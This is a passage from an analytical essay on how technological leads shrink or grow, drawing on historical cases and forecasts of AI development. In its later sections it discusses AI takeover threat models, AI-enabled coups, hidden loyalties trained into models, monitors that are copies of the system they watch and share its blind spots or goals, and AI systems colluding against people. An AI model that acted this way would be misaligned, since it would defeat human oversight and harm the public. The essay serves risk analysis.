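The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the United States tested the first one in July 1945. Most American forecasters had expected a much longer lag. According to War on the Rocks, Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) recounts that in April 1947 Groves and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer still believed the Soviets were ten years away. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the official forecasts of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates.

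| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Groves | About 1965 |
| October 1946 | ORE | 1950 to 1953 |
| April 1947 | Groves and Oppenheimer | About 1957 |
| April 1947 | US Naval Intelligence | 1952 at the earliest |
| December 1947 | ORE | Probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | ORE | Most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 20 September 1949 | ORE | Most likely mid-1953 |

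Burr (2009) points out that ORE issued the last of these forecasts three weeks after the Soviet test. After three years of further analysis, ORE's predicted dates were more precise but less accurate than those in its first forecast.

The analysts' main mistake was to treat a shortage of uranium as a firm limit. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and the analysts kept trusting them after better evidence came in. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The Soviets could only have wanted that much calcium to extract uranium, and it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. ORE inferred two large reactors from this, then dismissed the idea because the known ore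 could not supply them. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

ORE also based its timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had advantages the Americans had lacked. They knew that a bomb was possible, they had captured German scientists, and, by Burr's account, their spies saved them a year or two. Even without the spies, the Soviets would probably have had a bomb by 1951, two years before the date ORE considered most likely.

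The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years but was useful for less time than that. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Each took a large team about two days to assemble, and only around 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. If 50 bombs were enough for some purpose, the United States had a little over a year to use them before the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, and less if it needed 133.

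Some people wanted to use the lead while it lasted. Early in 1946 Groves argued that the United States should destroy the capacity of any country outside its alliances to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviets with war if they refused international control of the bomb. Truman's government never adopted such a policy. NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950, gives the clearest account of why. It held that most Americans would find a preventive war unacceptable, that a first strike would not make the Soviet leaders give in, and that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a preventive war that August, the White House disowned the speech.

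The monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, which began in June 1948. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain that summer, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. An airlift of food and coal kept the city going until the Soviets gave up in May 1949. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, but he had other reasons to avoid a war, and nobody can say how much it mattered. The evidence from after the monopoly ended is slightly better. Burr argues that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950. If so, the monopoly had restrained him somewhat, and the restraint ended when the monopoly did, so k was close to zero.

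### Omdurman

On 2 September 1898, about 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under Herbert Kitchener fought some 50,000 soldiers of Sudan's Mahdist state outside its capital, Omdurman. Kitchener had artillery, gunboats on the Nile and several dozen Maxim machine guns. The Mahdists charged across open ground in daylight. By noon, more than 10,000 of them were dead, compared with about 50 on Kitchener's side.

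The Mahdists had 13 years to catch up after they took Khartoum in 1885, but they probably fell further behind. They had captured thousands of modern rifles and some artillery there and when they destroyed an Egyptian army in 1883. But they could not make good ammunition or repair the guns properly, and Egypt and the European powers controlled most of the routes through which they could have bought more. Their rifles wore out while the British adopted the Maxim machine gun. Adoption capacity also mattered. Some Mahdist commanders wanted to attack at night, when the machine guns would have been much less effective, but their ruler decided against it.

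In March 1896, Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa after spending years buying rifles and artillery from Europeans, including the Italians. This suggests that access to suppliers made much of the difference between victory and defeat.

The British were also willing and able to use their lead in a way that Hongi and Truman were not. They wanted territory, and they had built a railway across the desert to bring up men and supplies. British control of Sudan lasted until 1956, long after the machine guns used in the conquest had stopped mattering. An actor that uses its lead to take control of government, land or the arms trade can keep the gain, because it can then stop the loser from catching up.

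### The conquistadors

All of these leads were large, but the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that a small lead can be enough for an actor to take over, even if it is not stronger than everyone else combined. His examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three had few men. Cortés set out with 600, along with 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The invaders also knew little about the places they attacked and often quarrelled among themselves. Kokotajlo thinks somewhat better technology and more experience of this kind of war made up for their small numbers.

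The most common objection is that disease had weakened the empires. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* treats it as no less important than Spanish arms and strategy in the city's fall in 1521. In Peru, it had probably killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, they would still have been far stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards. His critics think this underestimates the damage, because a state that loses most of its people, including its commanders and the farmers who feed its army, may lose nearly all its ability to fight.

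A larger problem with the argument from numbers is that the figure of 600 men leaves out Cortés's allies. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside him, and they made up most of the army that took Tenochtitlán. It's more accurate to say that a small group got control of a large coalition. In Kokotajlo's favour, making those alliances took skill, and the Spaniards, not their allies, ruled Mexico for the next three centuries.

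Disease does not explain Afonso's success. But he captured ports, which is much easier than conquering the country behind them if the attacker has stronger ships. Still, Malacca, which he took in 1511, was a city-state with many more people than his fleet.

These leads were also probably not small. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, horses, guns or ocean-going ships, and they could not get many of them in time. Cortés took Tenochtitlán about two and a half years after landing, and Pizarro entered the Inca capital a year after capturing the emperor. Where the fighting lasted longer, the lead shrank. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback in the sixteenth century and held most of their land until the nineteenth.

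Other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and four survived. The Mapuche killed Pedro de Valdivia, the conqueror of Chile, in 1553, and Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and that reading more history later did not change his overall opinion. His cases show that counting soldiers is a poor way to predict a conquest, especially when the defenders are divided. But he chose them for their success, so they are not evidence of how often a small group with such a lead succeeds.

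### Choosing a comparison

| | Time others had to catch up | Did the holder have enough to act? | Did it want lasting control? | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngāpuhi | 7 years until dominance ended, about 12 until rivals were fully armed | Yes, from about 1821 | No | Deaths and displacement, but little territory for Ngāpuhi |
| US atomic monopoly | 4 years | Barely, and late | No | Very little |
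| Omdurman | 13 years, and they fell further behind | Yes | Yes | British rule until 1956 |
| Cortés and Pizarro | 1 to 3 years | Only with local allies | Yes | About three centuries of Spanish rule |

Of the leaders in these cases, the Spaniards had the least time, yet they made some of the largest gains because their plan took less time than their opponents needed to respond. An analyst with a new case should therefore compare the lag with the time the holder's plan would take, and find out whether the followers can buy the technology from the same suppliers. The advantage will probably shrink early if they can, as in New Zealand, but it may grow if the holder or its friends control the supply, as in Sudan. The analyst should also consider whether the loser can undo the result. Deaths are permanent, and a country is very hard to recover from a victor who controls the arms trade, whereas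 a company can win back lost market share.

The criminal group's lead looks most like Ngāpuhi's. The banks can get the same model from the same developers or download an open one, and each large theft gives them another reason to do so quickly. Afterwards, the thieves only need to keep the money.

The choice of historical comparison can determine the forecast. Suppose an analyst thinks a company's lead has a 10% chance of giving it lasting dominance if the case is like the Musket Wars, 2% if it is like the atomic monopoly and 90% if it is like Omdurman. With weights of 60%, 35% and 5% on the three comparisons, the overall chance is about 11%. Moving 20 points of weight from the Musket Wars to Omdurman raises it to about 27%. Analysts can shift the weights without noticing, toward Omdurman if they already believe the company will dominate or toward the atomic monopoly if they doubt it.

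One precaution is to estimate w, g, L, s and k for the new case before considering any historical parallel, and to have a colleague who doesn't know the preferred conclusion choose the comparisons. Those should include failed attempts, which are harder to find because fewer people write about them. An analyst who relies heavily on a case should be able to say what evidence would make them stop relying on it. For Omdurman, that would be evidence that the followers have found a supplier.

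## Judging whether a lead in AI would shrink or grow

A musket of 1832 was much the same weapon as a musket of 1821, so the iwi who armed themselves against Ngāpuhi had a fixed target to reach. The rivals of a leading AI developer have to chase a moving one. By the time they match its current model it has a better one, and how much better depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every d months, then for a lag of L months

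lead = 2^(L / d)

If capability doubles every four months, an actor with a six-month lead is 2.8 times as capable as the follower. The same lead makes it 64 times as capable if capability doubles every month.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with about a 50% success rate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length used to double every seven months, but among more recent models it doubles about every 3.5 months. A developer six months ahead would therefore have had models that could complete tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival's at the old pace, and 3.3 times as long at the new one.

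A lag can get shorter while the lead grows. The midpoint of AISI's estimates of how far open-weight models lag at hacking fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 in July 2026. If capability, measured by task length, doubled every 3.5 months throughout, the lead fell from a factor of 4.9 to a factor of 3.0. But if the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.5, the lead rose from a factor of 2.2 to 3.0. Task length is only a rough stand-in for hacking ability, so neither result is a measurement, but a forecaster can't tell from the lag alone which is closer to the truth.

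### A model of two developers

What happens to a lead over time depends on whether better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. A small model of two developers shows how. It is an illustration, since nobody has a good measurement of its main parameter. Each developer's capability x grows at

dx/dt = r · x^φ

where r stands for the developer's resources, such as chips and staff, and φ (phi) for how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, r · x^(φ−1). If both developers have the same r, and x₁ is the leader, the ratio between them changes at

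d/dt ln(x₁/x₂) = r · (x₁^(φ−1) − x₂^(φ−1))

When φ is above 1, the leader grows faster in percentage terms and the ratio of leader to follower rises. When φ is exactly 1, both grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays the same. When φ is below 1, each gain is harder than the last, the follower grows faster in percentage terms, and the ratio falls towards 1.

Suppose the leader starts 20% ahead and r is 0.5 per year.

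| φ | Ratio at the start | After 12 months | After 18 months | Lag throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 4.6 months |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 4.0 months |

The follower goes through the same stages as the leader with a constant lag in months. With φ = 2, the formula gives the leader infinite capability after 20 months, so it can only describe a limited period.

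In principle, a forecaster can estimate φ from how long successive doublings take. Each takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before, which is half as long if φ is 2 and 41% longer if φ is 0.5. But developers also add chips and staff every year, which can shorten the doubling time even if φ is below 1. The estimate also depends on the unit of measurement, since the same progress can look exponential in task length and linear in index points.

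Resources matter as much as φ. If φ is 1 but the leader's r is 1.0 a year and the follower's is 0.7, the ratio between leader and follower grows by a factor of 1.8 in two years. Stealing a model therefore helps a thief less if the thief has fewer chips, because the theft closes the gap within a day but the gap then starts to widen again.

Steady copying works differently. Suppose the follower closes a fraction c of the remaining gap each year, on top of its own progress:

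dx₂/dt = r · x₂^φ + c · (x₁ − x₂)

If φ is 1 or less, any copying makes the ratio shrink. If φ is 2, the ratio shrinks only while c is larger than r · x₂, which is the growth rate the follower would have without copying. With r = 0.5 and c = 1, the ratio shrinks until the follower's capability reaches 2 and then begins to grow. A rate of copying that keeps rivals close today may therefore be too slow later, unless copying speeds up as growth does.

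Public research adds the same amount to both developers, which pushes the ratio towards 1. It also shortens the lag, an effect missing from one of the best-known arguments for a growing lead.

### Arguments that a lead would grow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares the lag between projects with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, a project with a lead of only a couple of months will probably finish it before the next project starts. If it takes years, several projects will go through it at the same time, and any one of them is less likely to be able to dominate the rest.

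Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a slow takeoff would be dangerous too. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Several times in the past 300 years, he argued, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier, because fleets and later aircraft became obsolete so quickly. If everything goes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. A company might build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while still using everyone else's. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over.

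In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, about sixteen months later, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 30 secret ideas and its rivals find ten a year, it is three years ahead. If public research then speeds up tenfold, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead. He compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

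It is unclear whether a company's lead in ideas or its lead in time matters more. When a reader suggested that the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo agreed that a better model might work that way. If so, a company whose lead in time is shrinking could still be getting more dangerous if its lead in ideas is growing. Either way, the share of progress that the leader makes in-house is now the number to estimate. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage, but he gave no calculation.

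*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a world in which that share is very high. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It uses its models for its own research, so each generation speeds up work on the next. China steals one of the models early in 2027, but it has far fewer chips and soon falls behind again. By the autumn, OpenBrain's AI systems make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The Chinese project is then about two months behind, a gap equal to almost nine years of progress at the old pace. The scenario shows how a lead could grow, but its numbers were chosen for the story, so it isn't evidence for them.

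Tom Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He assumes that AI and robots can do nearly all work, so output can go directly into making more workers, and larger economies grow faster. His growth curve is the φ = 2 case above. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

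Even on Davidson's assumptions, a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow everyone else, because the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade with each other and grow faster. It would need more than half of world output to do so. Davidson thinks this is possible, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Breaking off trade would hurt the leader as well, because no country makes every part of the supply chain for chips, but a country that expected to double its output at least once a year might accept a short setback.

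Davidson is fairly convinced by one objection, that other countries would copy the leader. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American companies would compete to sell AI services to them. A German factory that follows instructions from an American model still builds its robots in Germany, where they can build the next generation. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying, most likely by an alliance that extends today's export controls on chips. In the model's terms, he expects c to be high without such an effort.

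Davidson also considers a single company that has the only advanced AI, owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and has nine months before a rival catches up. To own more than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, the company would have to double its holdings every month, since nine doublings give $512 trillion. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because by then the company's AI might have improved well beyond the level he had assumed. The answer depends almost entirely on the doubling time, for which nobody has any data.

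### Arguments that a lead would shrink or matter less

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, argues that a very capable AI system would have to outperform people who use other AI tools, rather than people as they are now, because those tools will exist by the time the system does. She also doubts that greater intelligence brings power as reliably as the usual argument assumes. The cleverest people do not run the world, some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance, and an AI system that people do not trust may find it hard to own property or make deals. Companies already have goals of their own and do many things that no single person could, but they have not taken over.

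OpenAI's figures from the summer of 2026 give her first point some support. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that the company's AI agents completed successfully over six months. For long tasks, a person with an agent could do things that the agent alone could not. But this advantage is shrinking. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share of such tasks that agents completed without help rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. Speed also matters, because if agents come to need a person only for approval, a rival who checks every step will be safer but slower.

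Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as slowly as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work around it and cautious fields such as medicine adopt new tools late. They define power as the ability to change things in the world, and think people can limit an AI's power without limiting its capability. They think there are few real tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They predict that it will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion, especially if those people work in teams and use AI themselves. If they are right, φ is low for the capabilities that win conflicts, even if it is high for benchmarks.

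Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, answered them with the rest of the group in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that people were already adopting AI faster than the theory allowed, including in medicine, and that there is no good reason to think human ability is close to the upper limit. Slow adoption elsewhere also does less to prevent the *AI 2027* scenario than it might seem, because the growth in that scenario comes from AI research inside one company, which does not have to wait for hospitals or banks to change how they work.

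The two groups later found that they disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. In a joint article in November 2025, they agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until someone built a system that could replace people across nearly all work, and that the world would not look normal if someone built and deployed one soon. They still disagree mostly about whether and when that will happen. For forecasts covering the next year or two, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably the better guides to how fast banks, ministries and small firms change, but they are weaker guides to what happens inside the leading AI companies, where adoption has been quick.

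### One system or a small group in a society full of AI

Grace's argument suggests that everyone else's AI would keep a dangerous system or group in check. The simplest way this could fail is if everyone else's AI is weaker. Running many copies can make up for this in work that divides into small pieces, such as reading network logs, but if a model can't recognise a new kind of attack, a thousand copies of it will miss the attack too.

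Copies of one model share its blind spots. If a bank has three monitoring systems that each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 will get past all three. If all three run on the same model and miss the same attacks, one in ten will get through, the same as with a single monitor. If the danger is an AI system acting on its own and the monitors are copies of it, they may also share its goals. Models from different developers could also cooperate. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal at the expense of people in both countries.

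The last possibility is that one company controls most of the AI that should keep it in check. As an invented example using the earlier contest formula, a company's leaders use AI worth 10 units of strength to seize power, while the rest of society has 90 units. Their chance of success is 10%. If 80 of those 90 units run on the company's own servers and the company switches them off, each side has 10 units and the chance rises to 50%. If the company can make those 80 units work for its side instead, the chance is 90%.

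Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help. AI that outperforms experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking could take over much of their work. Forethought's summary of the research, *AI-enabled coups*, names the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that one could happen in established democracies too.

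One risk factor is AI that is loyal to a single leader, and another is a hidden loyalty trained into a model that others would struggle to detect. In both cases, AI that appears to belong to society would work for the plotters. A third is exclusive access. Davidson and his co-authors look for it between projects, where one may get far ahead of the rest, and within the leading projects, where a few people may be able to use a model that their colleagues cannot. Counting the companies that have good models would not reveal exclusive access within a company. To judge that access, a forecaster would need to know who inside the company can run its best model, how many copies they can run, and who else would see what they were doing.

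These are possibilities rather than estimates, because Davidson and his co-authors have no past AI-enabled coup to learn from. Some of the weaknesses are easy to reduce. A government that buys AI from several companies, and keeps some downloaded models on its own servers, has a counterweight that no single company can remove. The downloaded models will be some months behind the best, so their value as a counterweight depends on the size of the lead.

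### What the evidence of 2026 can show

The strongest evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from inside the companies. At OpenAI, agents did less work than people, measured in hours, until June 2026, but by mid-August they did 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures, because computing power and the tasks that agents do badly will then limit it. EconoTimes reports, for example, that in October agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users. The figures show that much research work has moved to agents, but not how much faster the models are improving as a result or whether OpenAI's rivals have gained less.

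*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's attempt to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

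A doubling of speed makes a given lag worth more, but it doesn't show that φ is above 1, because progress could double in speed once and then stay at the new rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that it will compound. He breaks the feedback into three stages: better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He became much more confident in the first stage. His view of the second changed less, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, even though it had not prevented the doubling. He changed his mind only a little about the third, and thinks it is still an open question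 whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

The two companies' histories suggest a more ordinary explanation for some of the speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each company's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies made the same improvement in training at different times. METR's finding partly fits this, since its team thought causes other than AI assistance had probably mattered more in late 2025.

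OpenAI held its lead over Anthropic for a while and then lost it. If the lead had compounded, Anthropic should have fallen further behind after 2024. This is one case, from a time when agents did far less of the research, so it is weak evidence about a company with much better agents. It does show that a rival can match a doubling in speed about a year later.

Another sign of acceleration is the faster fall in OpenAI's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that makes it a useful assistant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

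This change may be partly a recovery. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce the same bend in the curve even if AI systems had not helped with the research, and the faster growth would not last long. The loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The capability indexes show no comparable bend. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR researchers hypothesized in a note of 5 December that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, which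 could explain the mismatch. Until someone tests that hypothesis, a forecaster should not use the sevenfold figure as the growth rate in a lag-to-lead calculation.

This test also can't measure how far ahead OpenAI is, because the test text comes from OpenAI's own code and other companies can't score their models on it unless OpenAI shares it.

Measured lags compare actors directly, but they leave out models that developers have not released. Suppose the best open model is 5.5 months behind the best public one, and a developer's staff are already using a model four months ahead of the best public one. If capability doubles every 3.5 months, the lead over open models is a factor of 3.0 based on public models and 6.6 counting the unreleased model.

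Developers have reasons to hide this part of the lead. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, admits that publishing OpenAI's loss record shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, and says OpenAI published it because shared safety measures were more urgent. Pauses in release also make the lead harder to measure. While Anthropic holds back its new advanced models, open-weight developers can catch up with its public ones, and the measured lag will shrink regardless of Anthropic's internal progress.

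Overall, the evidence better supports faster progress at the leading developers than a self-reinforcing lead. That would start to change if one developer stayed ahead through several generations of models, the doubling time of its models' capability kept getting shorter, and rivals with similar numbers of chips failed to match it within a year. The doubling time is the easiest of these to track. A six-month lag would amount to a tenfold lead if capability doubled every 1.8 months, about half of METR's recent figure.

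A growing lead for the top AI developer is mostly bad for the criminal group, because the developer can let banks and software makers use its best model months before criminals get anything comparable. The model doesn't protect banks while the developer keeps it to itself, so the forecast has to include the developer's decision about whom to give it to and when.

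## Predicting how rivals react

The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. In 1942 Germany decided not to try to build one in time for the war, so for most of their project the Americans were racing a rival that was not close to having a bomb.

Rivals react to the capability they expect, often before it exists. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter more for the risk of war than the rival's actual progress. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both what an actor will have and what others will expect it to have soon. For example, banks that expect criminals to get a strong model may strengthen their security months before the first theft, unless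 earlier false alarms have led them to ignore warnings.

### The security dilemma

An actor that only wants to protect itself can still provoke a reaction. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz called this problem the *security dilemma*. When one state arms for its own safety, its neighbours can't be sure of its intentions, so they arm too, and all of them may end up poorer and no safer.

Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, which makes waiting dangerous, and preparations for defence look the same as preparations for attack. If defence is easier and the preparations look different, a state can protect itself without frightening anyone.

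AI does badly on the second test. A model that helps engineers find and repair software flaws can also help attackers find flaws to exploit. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

### Richardson's equations

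Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The terms k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much the cost of each side's own arms restrains it. The terms g and h stand for grievance or ambition, which pushes a side to arm regardless of what the other does, and each is negative if that side is content.

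If the levels stop changing, they are

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

The race settles at these levels if restraint outweighs reaction (ab > kl). If reaction outweighs restraint (kl > ab) and both sides have grievances, their arms grow without limit.

Suppose a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10. Both sides settle at 20. Then the first side becomes more ambitious and its g rises to 20.

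| Situation | First side | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| g rises to 20 and the rival stays at 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| g rises to 20 and the rival reacts | 33.3 | 26.7 | 6.7 |

If a forecast holds the rival fixed, 10 extra units of arms give the first side a lead of 10. Once the rival reacts, the first side needs 13.3 extra units to get a lead of 6.7. When the two sides have the same a and the same k, the share of the lead that survives is a / (a + k), which is always more than half if the race settles. In this model, matching never removes the lead, but the first side may need a very large buildup to gain a small one. With k = l = 0.9, both sides start at 100, and the first side has to add almost 53 units to gain a lead of about 5.

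The lead also depends on how quickly the rival reacts. If the rival notices the build-up late, the lead may come close to 10 before falling to 6.7. If it sees the build-up coming and arms early, the lead may never exceed 6.7.

A third actor can upset a stable balance between two others. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that three countries may be unstable together even if each pair would be stable. If the fatigue coefficient, a, is 1 and each country reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6, any two of them would settle. With three, each country's total reaction is 1.2, which exceeds a, so the race never settles. A forecaster who studies only the two leading AI developers could miss this instability.

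The forecast also depends on what the rival is reacting to. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, describes a second version of Richardson's arms race model, in which each side reacts to the gap between them instead of to the other's total. This version always settles. A rival that only wants to match the other side will therefore behave very differently from one that feels threatened by every weapon the other side has.

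### The dreadnought race

In December 1906 the British navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten heavy guns where earlier ones usually had four. Its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. It outclassed every older battleship, and Britain had more of those than any other country, roughly twice as many as Germany.

The dreadnought devalued the old battleships of Britain's rivals, but also the lead in old battleships that Britain had spent decades building. For example, if Britain had 40 old battleships and Germany 20, Germany would need 20 more of the same kind to draw level. If one dreadnought was worth three old ships, Germany would need only seven more dreadnoughts than Britain.

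Declining to build the ship would not have protected Britain's lead. In early 1905 the US Congress had approved two battleships with a similar arrangement of guns, and Japan was working on one. Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the British design through, reasoned that if other navies were going to build such ships anyway, Britain should have them first. Some historians think he was then more concerned with saving money and with the French and Russian navies than with Germany.

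Germany started no new battleships for nearly two years while it worked on a response. It then had to widen the Kiel Canal, which was too small for the new ships. In 1908 it passed a law that provided for four dreadnoughts or battlecruisers (faster ships with lighter armour) in each of the next four years.

| Budget year | Ordered by Britain | Ordered by Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 |
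| 1910 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 |

The British government had kept its 1908 order small partly in the hope that Germany would also show restraint. Instead, rumours spread that Germany was secretly building faster than its law allowed. In March 1909 ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 of the new ships by the spring of 1912, though it turned out to have nine. The cabinet had been arguing over whether to order four or six, but it ordered eight, and Australia and New Zealand paid for two more.

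That year Winston Churchill, by then the minister for the navy, announced how Britain would react to German shipbuilding. It would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany had planned and would build two for every ship that Germany added to the plan. Rivals rarely announce their reactions in advance, so forecasters should look for statements like this one.

When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17 or 18. Armaments firms in both countries had profited from building these ships. Britain had kept its lead, though it was proportionally smaller than before *Dreadnought* and had cost a great deal. Germany gained less, because its fleet did not keep Britain out of the war and spent most of it in port, and building it had helped push Britain towards France and Russia.

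A forecaster in 1906 who assumed Germany would not respond to Britain's new battleship would have predicted that Britain was about to become unbeatable at sea. One who looked only at the older British ships it made obsolete would have predicted that Britain was about to lose its lead. Both would have missed that Britain could build big ships faster than Germany and was willing to pay for them. Once a new technology makes existing stocks obsolete, how fast each side can build replacements matters more than what it already owns.

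### The bomber and missile gaps

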